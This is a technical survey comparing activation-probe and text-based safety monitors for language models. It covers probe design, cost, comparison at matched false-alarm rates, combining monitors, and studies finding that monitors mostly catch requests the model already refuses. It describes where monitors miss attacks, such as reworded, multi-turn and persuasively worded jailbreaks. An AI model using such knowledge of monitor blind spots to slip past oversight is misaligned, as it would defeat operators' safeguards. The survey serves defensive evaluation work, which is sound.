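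A single "error rate" can be ambiguous. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts automatically, users appeal 1,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 500. The reversals are 5% of removals but 50% of appeals. Neither figure is the false-alarm rate, because calculating that requires the number of harmless posts the system examined. Users who didn't appeal may also have lost harmless posts, and appeals don't measure the harm the system missed.

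Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is more specific about what a company should weigh. Its codes of practice recommend that certain services use hash matching to find child sexual abuse images, and that they balance precision and recall appropriately. The company should consider the risk of such material on its service, the share of detected content that is a false alarm, and how well its own processes catch those errors. A service with thorough human review can therefore justify a lower threshold than one that removes content automatically.

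OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company hasn't said which figures it will include and hasn't committed to publishing account bans or referrals by country.

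## Activation-based and text-based monitors at the same false-alarm rate

An operator wants the monitor that detects the most harm at an acceptable false-alarm rate. In published tests, good activation probes have detected about as much as small or medium-sized text-based monitors while adding almost no computation. Text-based monitors that use the strongest language models have usually detected more than the probes. Averaging the scores of a probe and a text-based monitor has often worked better than using either one alone.

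### How a probe is built

A developer first chooses which layers of the model the probe will read. Kramár and colleagues used one layer, halfway through the Gemini model. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They chose it by training an early design on part of their data and testing it on the rest. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long list. About 1.4% of the attacks in their test succeeded against this probe, and probes that read fewer layers all did worse.

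The developer also needs to combine the token scores into one, and the best way to do this depends on where the harm appears in the text. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results at recognising high-stakes conversations with a plain average and two weighted averages, all of which use every token. Using only the last token worked badly, which they think is because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole context.

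Plain averaging did much worse on requests for help with cyberattacks, where the harmful part can be a small share of the text. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, it missed 63% of multi-turn attacks and 70% of known jailbreaks. Poor training may explain some of these misses. On a set of unrelated tasks, their averaging probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for a standard linear classifier from earlier work. The researchers attribute this gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes.

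A monitor that can stop an answer partway has to score it while the model is still writing, so one high-scoring token could block a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the logits of 16 neighbouring tokens during training. If 15 tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8, that one token would look almost certainly harmful by itself, but the average is −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 20%. Averaging over far fewer or far more tokens lets more attacks through.

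In use, the probe keeps a running average instead:

average(t) = α · score(t) + (1 − α) · average(t − 1)

This requires storing only one number between tokens. The 2025 version by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used an α of 0.5. At that setting, one token with a score of 1 after a run of zeros raises the average to 0.5, and four such tokens in a row raise it to 0.94.

Training has a further difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless questions and only one turns harmful later. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a 50% probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the training loss at each token by a weight:

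w(t) = exp(z(t) / τ) / Σ exp(z(s) / τ)

Here z(t) is the smoothed logit at token t, the sum runs over all scored tokens s, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. At their setting of τ = 1, a token with a logit of 3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one with a logit of −4. Low scores before the harm appears in a harmful exchange therefore add almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless exchange, the highest scores get most of the weight, so training lowers the scores most likely to cause false alarms.

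Probes trained with neither smoothing nor weighting let the most attacks through. Each technique helped separately, and the combination worked best.

### What a probe costs

A simple probe needs very little computation, but the system also has to copy the activations out of the model. Gao measured the effect of this copying for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. It added no measurable delay to a single request and increased the processing time for a batch of eight by 0.067%. The copy took up between 4 and 41 MiB of memory.

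Probes that use attention take little computation too. From each token's activations, such a probe calculates a value v(t) and a weight exp(s(t)), and its score is the weighted average of the values. Kramár and colleagues point out that it can update this average without going back to earlier tokens. Two running totals are enough:

N(t) = N(t − 1) + exp(s(t)) · v(t)

D(t) = D(t − 1) + exp(s(t))

score = N(t) / D(t)

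The work for each new token therefore stays the same however long the conversation gets.

Some probe designs need more computation than others. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried ending the prompt with a question about whether it contained harmful biological information, then reading the activations at the last token. This gathers the relevant information at that token, but the model has to process the extra text. They estimated the overhead at about 3% of the guarded model's computation, compared with an illustrative 0.1% for an ordinary probe.

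Saving activations for training can take up a lot of storage. All the layers in the earlier Gemma 3 27B example produce about 188,000 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the activations for a 1,000-token exchange take up 377 MB, compared with about 8 MB for one layer. Kramár and colleagues think this explains why their advice differs from Anthropic's. They save activations to disk because they use only one layer, whereas Cunningham and colleagues use many layers and find it faster to recompute the activations during training.

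A probe is also specific to the model whose activations it was trained on. An operator who switches to a new model generally has to train a new probe. A text-based monitor can keep running, though its threshold may need checking.

### What a fair comparison keeps fixed

To compare two monitors fairly, a researcher sets their thresholds so that both flag the same share of the same harmless messages. Both monitors should also be trained on the same examples and applied to the same text at the same point in the conversation. If one monitor covers the question and answer while the other covers only the question, the extra text, rather than the use of activations, may explain a higher detection rate.

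It matters what text each monitor can read, because activations add no information to the text that produced them. A fixed model's activations A are a function of its input O, A = f(O). Gao points out that any rule h that uses the activations is therefore also a rule that uses the text, h(f(O)). With unlimited training data and computation, a text-based monitor could do at least as well as any probe on the same input. The practical advantage of a probe is that a large model has already interpreted the text. If a probe does better because the text-based monitor wasn't given the system's hidden instructions, the test mainly shows that the instructions were useful.

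F1 scores can't replace a comparison at the same false-alarm rate, because they depend on how much of the test set is harmful. Suppose monitor A detects 90% of harmful messages at a 5% false-alarm rate, and monitor B detects 75% at 0.1%. If half the test messages are harmful, A has the higher F1, 0.92 against B's 0.86. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, A's F1 falls to 0.004 and B's to 0.13, so B ranks first.

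AUROC can also rank monitors in the wrong order for a fixed false-alarm rate. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, a prompted Llama-3.1-8B had a lower AUROC than the probes but a higher detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The main comparisons meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Comparison | False-alarm rates | Training | Material read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | matched at 0.1% of WildChat | same exchanges, with different labels for the probe | whole exchange |
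| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | compared over the range from 0.1% to 10% | same prompts | prompt only |
| McKenzie and colleagues | matched at 1% | same examples for probes and fine-tuned models, instructions for prompted ones | same conversation |
| Gao | same limit, but different actual rates | same training cases | same visible history |
| Kramár and colleagues | not matched | labelled examples for probes, an instruction for language models | prompt only |

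### Anthropic's comparisons

Cunningham and colleagues compared their all-layer probe with two text-based classifiers from the earlier cascade, the one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the one about a third its size. They set each monitor's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, then tested the monitors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about weapons. The training data contained no exchanges from these people.

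The probe let fewer attacks succeed than the smaller text-based classifier and almost as few as the Haiku one, which is a strong result for a monitor that needs almost no computation. But the probe also flagged more of the harmless scientific requests. Matching the monitors' false-alarm rates on scientific questions instead of WildChat would have required a higher threshold for the probe, and it would probably have detected fewer attacks.

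The probe's training labels were also different. A larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, gave each exchange a probability of harm instead of a yes-or-no label. This probably made little difference, because the original labels produced similar results.

The test may underestimate how often attacks succeed, because an attack counted as blocked if the monitor raised an alarm at any point in the answer, even after the model had written something harmful. Test inputs were also truncated to at most 20,000 tokens of context, so the results are weak evidence about very long inputs. The attacks were a fixed collection, so nobody was adapting them to get past this probe.

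Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reported results less favourable to probes in a 2025 study. They trained every monitor on about 70,000 prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons, and compared detection at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

| Monitor | Approximate extra computation, as a share of the guarded model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 0.1% | below the smallest text-based classifier (0.6%) |
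| Probe, highest running average | 0.1% | between text-based classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Guarded model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | similar to a text-based classifier costing 25% |

Even here, the better probe did as well as text-based classifiers that used at least 20 times as much computation. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one did not clearly improve performance.

The newer probe's extra layers, smoothing and weighted loss may explain why it did better against text-based monitors than the older probe did, since each improved results in the 2026 tests. The two studies also used different attacks and classifiers, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the probe.

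The 2025 study's harmless test data included OR-Bench, which has many borderline requests, so a threshold that flagged 1% of that data would probably flag a much smaller share of ordinary traffic. The researchers note that they could have trained the smaller text-based classifiers for longer, which might have reduced the probes' advantage.

The choice of test data also affected how the models compared. The partly retrained models had a higher loss on validation data than fully trained models that did equally well on the final test. The researchers suggest that starting from a larger model helped the partly retrained models handle unfamiliar inputs. Testing only on data resembling the training examples could therefore have underrated them.

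### Earlier and smaller tests

McKenzie and colleagues measured 43% detection for the best probe and 55% for the best language model at a 1% false-alarm rate. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from early 2025 designs that used Llama 3 or Gemma 3 models. The researchers trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, a demanding test of generalisation. But they also removed ambiguous cases, which made the task easier than it would be on live traffic.

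The smallest of the six collections had 86 test conversations, half of them low-stakes. One false alarm among the 43 low-stakes conversations is a rate of 2.3%, so a 1% limit allows none. The detection rate at that limit therefore depends heavily on the highest-scoring low-stakes conversation.

Gao cites *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper by Oam Patel and Rowan Wang, as an earlier comparison at low false-alarm rates. He lists its baseline as a strong text-based monitor. His own tests compared text, activations and a combination of both in three of the settings described earlier. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate on test data.

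| Setting | Limit | Text only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 5% | 38% / 0.3% | 50% / 1.0% | 64% / 0.7% |
| High-stakes requests | 10% | 67% / 5.0% | 65% / 2.0% | 74% / 2.3% |
| Refusals | 5% | 61% / 4.7% | 72% / 1.8% | 72% / 2.4% |
| Refusals | 10% | 74% / 11.8% | 78% / 8.7% | 78% / 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 5% | 5% / 2.7% | 5% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
| AgentDojo | 10% | 58% / 20.0% | 53% / 18.7% | 58% / 20.0% |

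Two monitors with the same limit can raise very different numbers of false alarms. At the 10% limit, the text-based monitor detected slightly more high-stakes requests than the probe but raised 2.5 times as many false alarms. With a lower threshold, the probe would have come closer to the text-based monitor's false-alarm rate and might have detected more.

The evidence for activation-based monitors is strongest for refusals, where the probe detected more and raised fewer false alarms at both limits. At the 5% limit, it led by 10.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 13.9). The text-based monitor was a strong baseline because it included a 14-billion-parameter model's predictions about a 3-billion-parameter model. But the task was to predict what the guarded model would do, and that model's own activations may be unusually informative about this, so the result may not carry over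 to detecting harmful requests.

The evidence for high-stakes requests is weaker. The text-based monitor for these requests used only wording, so a language model might have closed the gap. The probe's 12-point lead at the 5% limit was also within the margin of error, but the combined monitor's 26-point lead exceeded it. Activations gave no clear advantage in AgentDojo.

### Prompted models with a fixed verdict

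Kramár and colleagues compared weighted errors instead of matching false-alarm rates, because their prompted Gemini models returned only a verdict. A different instruction can change such a model's error rates, but the eight others they tried mostly traded false alarms for misses, and none lowered both rates.

Another option is to use the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible answers. McKenzie and colleagues gave each model two possible continuations of its instructions, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other calling it low-stakes. They then calculated

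score = P(high-stakes) / (P(high-stakes) + P(low-stakes))

If researchers have access to the probabilities of the model used as a text-based monitor, they can turn its verdict into a graded score and set a threshold that gives the monitor the same false-alarm rate as a probe.

The table shows the published Gemini results by type of error. Both probe columns use the design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments. The first column is based on their main weights, and the second on their earlier weights, which put less emphasis on misses.

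| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Probe, main weights | Probe, earlier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short ordinary prompts | 0.25% | 0.20% | 0.75% | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| False alarms, long ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| False alarms, short hard negatives | 14.1% | 6.7% | 25.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| False alarms, multi-turn hard negatives | 19.7% | 13.1% | 14.8% | 11.5% | 1.6% |
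| Misses, short attacks | 8.6% | 16.0% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Misses, long attacks | 6.1% | 13.4% | 55.4% | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Misses, multi-turn attacks | 13.5% | 20.9% | 27.4% | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Misses, known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Misses, attacks reworded by a model | 20.7% | 33.9% | 41.8% | 42.5% | 69.6% |

With the main weights, Flash had the lowest overall test error at 2.04%, followed by Pro at 2.21%, the selected probe at 2.64% and Flash Lite at 3.71%. According to the paper's text, another version of the probe beat all the language models, but that version's error in the results table is 2.50%, higher than both Flash and Pro. With the earlier weights, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, lower than Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%. Most of the confidence intervals reported for the main weights overlap, so these small differences can't establish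 which monitor is better.

The table allows a rough comparison at matched false-alarm rates. With the earlier weights, the probe flagged almost the same share of short ordinary prompts as Pro did. The probe missed 16.7% of short attacks and Pro missed 16.0%, a difference of about six attacks. The probe raised far fewer false alarms than Pro on hard negatives but missed about twice as many of the multi-turn and reworded attacks. Flash missed 9% of short attacks at a slightly higher false-alarm rate, but it flagged seven times as many short hard negatives as the probe.

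The probe with the main weights and Flash Lite both flagged about 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, so they can be compared in the same way. The probe caught more short attacks and flagged about a quarter as many short hard negatives. It missed 3% of long attacks, compared with 55% for Flash Lite, but the probe flagged more long ordinary prompts.

Setting the monitors to the same false-alarm rate on short ordinary prompts doesn't make their rates equal on other inputs. Training may also explain the probe's advantage on hard negatives, because the paper's overview lists hard negatives in the probe's training data, while the language models had only an instruction. The comparison suggests that a good probe can be about as accurate on short requests as a model that costs much more to run, and that language models are better at detecting attacks that differ more from the probe's training examples.

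Even small differences in false-alarm rates can make a comparison misleading. One probe that AlphaEvolve designed missed 9.7% of short attacks at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% on short ordinary prompts. With the earlier weights, the same design missed 23.7%, or 14 percentage points more, at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. The threshold may not explain the whole change, because the researchers selected the best trained copy separately for each set of weights.

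Results also varied more among probes than among language models. With the main weights, overall errors ranged from 2.4% to 38% for probes and from 2.0% to 3.7% for the three Gemini models. A typical probe of the best design had an error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for one that averaged all tokens. Training 100 copies of a probe and keeping the one that did best on validation data typically reduced the error by only 0.3 percentage points. A developer whose first probe does badly should therefore try other designs before concluding that a text-based monitor works better.

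### Averaging a probe with a text-based monitor

On the 7,000 exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues also tested pairs of monitors by taking a weighted average of their logits, as Anthropic's production cascade does. They again set each pair to flag 0.1% of WildChat. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier let the fewest attacks succeed, far fewer than either monitor alone. Averaging the two text-based classifiers took more computation but brought only a modest improvement.

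The likely reason is that the probe and the text-based classifier make less similar errors, as their lower correlation on these exchanges suggested. In the earlier bell-curve example, suppose two monitors each detect 62% of harmful exchanges at a 0.05% false-alarm rate, and their scores have correlation ρ among both harmful and harmless exchanges. Averaging their scores leaves the distance between the harmful and harmless groups unchanged but multiplies the spread within each group by √((1 + ρ)/2).

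| Correlation between the monitors | Detection by the average at 0.05% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 (identical rankings) | 62% |
| 0.9 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 81% |

A second monitor that nearly duplicates the first adds little, even if it is very good on its own. An operator adding a monitor to an existing text-based one should therefore measure detection for the pair, because the monitor that performs best alone may not improve the pair's detection the most.

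Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair using the test attacks, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new data. For the probe and the Haiku classifier, this probably had little effect because equal weights worked almost as well. In Gao's results, using both kinds of input clearly helped with high-stakes requests, but for refusals it did no better than activations alone at the 5% limit.

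### How many labelled examples a probe needs

A prompted language model needs no training examples, which helps when a developer has seen only a few cases of a new harm. Probes often need fewer examples than fine-tuned language models. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes learned from limited data about as well as a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and better than a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The plain-average probe worked best with the smallest training sets, and the attention and softmax probes overtook it with more data.

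Examples from the setting where the monitor will run are especially useful. Adding as few as 32 to the synthetic training data noticeably improved the probes, and adding more raised their AUROC above that of a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The synthetic data still helped when 256 of these examples were available. These results are averages of AUROC, so they don't show how much detection improved at a low false-alarm rate.

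Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, measured detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. They trained probes to recognise spam and dishonest answers from as few as one to ten positive examples. They compared balanced training sets with sets that added many negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The table shows the average change in detection for their five best designs.

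| Task | Change with 1 to 10 positive examples | Change with 50 to 150 positive examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +9.3 points | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | +3.4 points | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | −3.1 points | −5.9 points |

Extra negative examples therefore helped on the kind of data the probe had trained on, but slightly reduced detection on a different kind. This is a risk for a harm monitor, because live traffic rarely matches its training data.

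Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam examples. Doubling the positive examples this way raised detection by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling them with real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many made results worse, probably because the probes learned the language model's style. Probes on larger models tended to need fewer positive examples.

These tasks are easier than detecting dangerous requests, because spam is a simple concept for a modern language model and the researchers kept only cases where the model appeared to know the right answer. They didn't include a text-based monitor, so their results can't show whether activation-based or text-based monitors need fewer examples.

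Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on only about a quarter of their training exchanges because adding more didn't improve it. But even if ten harmful examples were enough to train a probe, setting its threshold for a very low false-alarm rate would still require the thousands of harmless examples described earlier.

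## What monitors catch that the model would not refuse anyway

A monitor that blocks answers prevents harm only when the model would otherwise have answered. Two studies from September and October 2026 suggest that monitors are weakest on these requests. In the first, all seven monitors caught a smaller share of the harmful requests that the model answered than of those it refused. In the second, only 15 of 38 activation-based monitors clearly caught more harmful prompts than the model's own refusals did at the same false-alarm rate. Those 15 largely tracked the model's decision to refuse.

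### Alarms on requests the model already refuses

Suppose the model in the service with 1,000 harmful exchanges a day would refuse 900 of them and answer 100. A monitor detects 90% of the 1,000, but these are 860 that the model would refuse and only 40 that it would answer. The monitor therefore cuts harmful answers from 100 to 60. A second monitor that detects just 60% overall, but catches 90 of the 100, would cut them to 10. If a is the share of harmful requests that the model would answer, and d_ans is the monitor's detection rate on those requests, then

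share of harmful requests answered despite the monitor = a · (1 − d_ans)

The detection rate on refused requests doesn't appear in this formula. It still matters if alarms go to a reviewer or count against an account, because someone whose request the model refuses may try again. Similarly, a false alarm that blocks a harmless request doesn't leave the user worse off if the model would have refused it anyway.

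When a guarded system refuses, either the monitor or the model may be responsible. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted monitor blocks and model refusals separately for WildGuard, a text-based safety classifier, in front of two open models. On disguised harmful prompts, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100, and the models refused another 34 to 44. Adding WildGuard lowered the share of attacks that succeeded by only 9 to 20 percentage points, so apparently only about a third to two thirds of its blocks prevented a harmful answer. The rest stopped prompts that would have failed anyway. WildGuard blocked 98 of every 100 when the researchers gave it the plain request behind each disguised prompt, but no operator would have that information.

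### The refusal as a detector

Researchers can score a model's refusals like a monitor's alarms. The share of harmful prompts the model refuses is its detection rate, and the share of harmless prompts it refuses is its false-alarm rate. The model has a single operating point, like a monitor that returns only a verdict. To compare another monitor with the model, researchers can set the monitor's threshold so that it flags as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

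*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares harm monitors with the models' own refusals for 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The test set had 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts. These were existing requests, reworded so that harmful ones seemed more innocent and harmless ones more suspicious. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list.

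The researchers recorded activations at two points: where the user's instruction ends, and at the final token before the model starts its reply. The text between these two positions is the same for every request, but by the second position the model's internal state already determines how the reply will begin.

One of the monitors was Latent Guard, which Jiachen Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025. It compares a prompt's activations h with the average activations of harmful and harmless training prompts, μ⁺ and μ⁻:

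score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ⁺) − cos(h, μ⁻)]

Here cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Latent Guard needed only 100 training examples of each class, while the linear probe and the first two text-based classifiers in the table used the same 2,000 examples of each. All figures are medians over the 15 models, and the median false-alarm rate was 4.5%.

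| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal | – | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard | activations, end of instruction | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Linear probe | activations, end of instruction | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Word-frequency classifier | text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | text | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 0.81 | 39.5% |
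| Latent Guard | activations, just before the reply | 0.78 | 43.9% |

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a small language model produces to represent a text's meaning. The classifier based on embeddings did as well as the linear probe, so the larger models' activations at the end of the instruction gave no overall advantage. Replacing the two linear classifiers with small neural networks raised detection to 34.9% for embeddings and 36.0% for activations, still close to a tie. The linear probe was clearly better on one group of prompts that used persuasive arguments. Its AUROC there was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's, and it was better in all 15 models.

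Ranking the monitors by AUROC again gave the wrong order. Latent Guard, applied just before the reply, had a lower AUROC than the linear probe, but its detection rate on harmful prompts was 12 percentage points higher. On held-out prompts from the same sources as the training data, every activation-based monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998, so that test would not have revealed any of these differences.

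Jev, a classifier that TypeSafe runs as an online service, did far better than everything in the table. It checks each prompt against a written definition of harm, and it caught 66.8% of the harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate. That was about 30 percentage points more than the models' own refusals caught, and Jev beat the refusals for all 15 models. A text-based monitor can therefore catch many harmful prompts that these models answer. But every score requires a call to the service, and TypeSafe hasn't published the training data, so outsiders can't check whether Jev was trained on similar prompts.

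### Where a gain over the refusal comes from

Let π be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. The monitor flags a share h_ref of those prompts and a share h_ans of the harmful prompts that the model answers. Its detection rate is π · h_ref + (1 − π) · h_ans, and subtracting the refusal's detection rate π gives

gain = −π · (1 − h_ref) + (1 − π) · h_ans

The first term is the monitor's loss from missing prompts the model refused, and the second is its gain from flagging prompts the model answered.

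Google's Gemma-3-12B refused 32.5% of the harmful prompts. At the matched threshold, Latent Guard, applied just before the reply, flagged 95% of the prompts Gemma refused and 24% of those it answered. The refused prompts it missed made up 1.6% of all harmful prompts (0.325 × 0.05), and the answered prompts it caught made up 16.2% (0.675 × 0.24). The monitor therefore caught 14.6 percentage points more than refusal did, which matches the published 14.7 apart from rounding. Llama-3-8B refused 63.7%, which left fewer answered prompts for the monitor to catch. The monitor lost 7.6 points on refused prompts and gained 4.4 on answered ones, so it caught slightly fewer harmful prompts than refusal did.

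Subtracting the median refusal rate from the median detection rate does not give the median gain. The difference between 43.9% and 32.1% is 11.8 points, but the median gain is 7.4 points, because each median comes from a different model. The detection rate is from Gemma-3-4B, the refusal rate is from Gemma-3-27B, and the gain is from Qwen2.5-7B. Putting the median values of π, h_ref and h_ans into the formula gives a third figure, about 10 points.

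The matched comparison also treats the monitor as a replacement for the refusal, but an operator would run both. With Gemma-3-12B, the model and the monitor together would stop about 49% of the harmful prompts (32.5% plus 16.2%). Their combined false-alarm rate would be between 3.4% and 6.8%, depending on how often both make mistakes on the same harmless prompts. A monitor that performs only as well as the refusal could still be worth adding if it catches different prompts.

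### Monitors that copy the refusal decision

Mishra and colleagues wanted to know whether a monitor's score reflects how harmful the prompt is or whether the model is about to refuse. These are hard to tell apart because models refuse mostly harmful prompts, so the researchers used pairs of models and only the prompts that one refused and the other answered.

Suppose the monitors for models A and B gave every prompt the same score, because both looked only at the prompt. If that score ranked the prompts that A refused above those that A answered 70% of the time, it would rank the prompts that B refused above those that B answered only 30% of the time, because A's refusals are B's answers. The two AUROC values would add up to 1. The researchers therefore measured

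Π = AUROC for A + AUROC for B − 1

Π is zero if the monitors' scores depend only on the prompt, and positive if each monitor follows its own model. For Latent Guard, the median Π over pairs of models was 0.05 at the end of the instruction and 0.42 just before the reply. It was 0.49 for a direct measure of the model's decision, the probability that its reply would open with a typical refusal word.

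The 38 monitors fell into two groups, with none in between. The 15 with Π of at least 0.25 all read the last token before the reply, and their median gains over the refusal were 4 to 10 percentage points. The other 23 had Π of at most 0.18 and median gains of at most 3 points. The monitors share designs and training data, so they are not 38 independent pieces of evidence.

Two other results suggest that the better monitors track the model's decision about whether to refuse. Four monitors built to detect an upcoming refusal caught 40% to 45% of harmful prompts, about the same as Latent Guard in the same position. Training a linear probe in that position on more examples of harm made it worse. Its median gain fell from 8.2 points with 100 examples per class to −2.5 with 2,000, and Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12.

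Much of the gain apparently came from refusals that the phrase list had missed. A language model checked 135 replies that the list had counted as answers to harmful prompts, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others gave partial or sanitised help or refused in different words. The researchers also read the openings of 12 replies whose prompts the monitor had flagged, and three or four complied outright, so the monitor did catch some real harm. Better labels would raise the refusal's detection rate and shrink the gains in the table.

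A monitor that tracks the model's decision whether to refuse also repeats the model's mistakes. One harmless prompt asked for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and Latent Guard flagged it just before the reply but not at the end of the instruction. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard flagged it at the end of the instruction but not just before the reply. If persuasive wording leads the model to answer a harmful prompt, the same wording lowers the monitor's score, so the monitor is a poor independent check.

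These results don't directly apply to the probes in Anthropic's and Google's systems. Mishra and colleagues tested only monitors that read a single token position, not monitors that combine scores from many tokens or keep reading while the model writes its answer.

### How the harmless prompts change the ranking

Of the 536 harmless prompts, 300 were harmless requests in the style of a known jailbreak, and 236 were ordinary requests with one or two alarming words. The refusal's median false-alarm rate was about 4% on each kind. The table shows each monitor's median gain over the refusal, in percentage points, when the researchers matched false alarms on all the harmless prompts or on one kind.

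| Monitor | All harmless prompts | Jailbreak style only | Alarming words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | −10.2 | −13.8 | −2.2 |
| Linear probe, end of instruction | −2.0 | −7.9 | +47.1 |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | +7.4 | +9.5 | +11.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +6.8 | +6.4 | +3.1 |

When the harmless prompts were limited to those with alarming words, the linear probe went from slightly worse than the model's refusals to far better than anything else in the table. Its harmless training examples came largely from benchmarks of requests that sound alarming, so it had learned to let such requests pass and could use a low threshold. But at that threshold it flagged 59% of the harmless prompts written in a jailbreak style, compared with 4% for the refusals.

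Setting the threshold on ordinary harmless prompts would have been even more misleading. When the researchers set the monitors to flag such prompts as often as the models refused them, about 1% of the time, the linear probe caught more than 70% of the harmful prompts that the models had answered in two of the three groups. But it also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 37%.

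The matched thresholds are imprecise too. At a false-alarm rate of 4.5% on 536 harmless prompts, the threshold depends on only about 24 flagged prompts. If those prompts were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 7%. The number of flagged prompts ranged from about seven for Qwen2.5-14B to about 83 for Llama-3-8B. The 95% confidence intervals for the gains account for this imprecision, and Latent Guard just before the reply still clearly beat the refusal for 12 of the 15 models.

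### Detection on requests the model answers

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured detection separately on the requests a model answers. The test used 647 harmful requests, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Karne sampled eight replies to each version from Google's Gemma-4-31B and counted a version as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

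Each monitor's threshold flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat messages. The table shows the results on the indirect versions.

| Monitor | AUROC | Detected, among requests refused | Detected, among requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
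| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

The first four monitors read text and the last three read activations. On refused requests, the activation-based monitors did at least as well as the best text-based ones, but they detected only 21% to 24% of answered requests. This fits the finding that some of them track how the model itself classifies the request. A developer who tested only on refused requests would choose the attention probe, although WildGuard caught more than twice as many of the answered requests.

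The gap is probably not due entirely to the answered requests being milder than the refused ones. In each of Karne's eight categories of harm, the text-based monitors together detected more of the refused requests than of the answered ones. The model also refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered softer versions of them, and two automatic graders agreed that 86% of these requests had received at least one harmful answer.

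The size of the gap is less certain. It is only eight points for gpt-oss-safeguard, whose scores were so close to the maximum that 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed between runs. Karne therefore took a majority vote over three runs. On a second model, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-safeguard had no measurable gap on indirect requests, but the other three text-based monitors still had one.

### Looser thresholds

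Lowering the threshold catches more of the answered requests. The next table shows what share of the 344 requests each monitor missed at three false-alarm rates on WildChat.

| Monitor | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 98% | 93% | 79% |
| Qwen3Guard | 100% | 71% | 25% |
| WildGuard | 87% | 51% | 11% |
| Attention probe | 98% | 75% | 27% |

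Karne concludes that a looser threshold does not close the gap, because every monitor still detected a larger share of refused requests than of answered ones at every false-alarm rate tested. That is true, but the absolute improvement is large for three of the four monitors. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the service with 10 million exchanges a day would have about a million false alarms daily, so an operator could use such a threshold only to decide which exchanges get a second check.

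The results also depend on which harmless messages are used to set the thresholds. At the thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of conversations. When Karne raised the thresholds to flag 1% of that collection, WildGuard missed 258 of the 344 instead of 177, and Qwen3Guard missed 330 instead of 245.

### Retraining a monitor and the false alarms it causes

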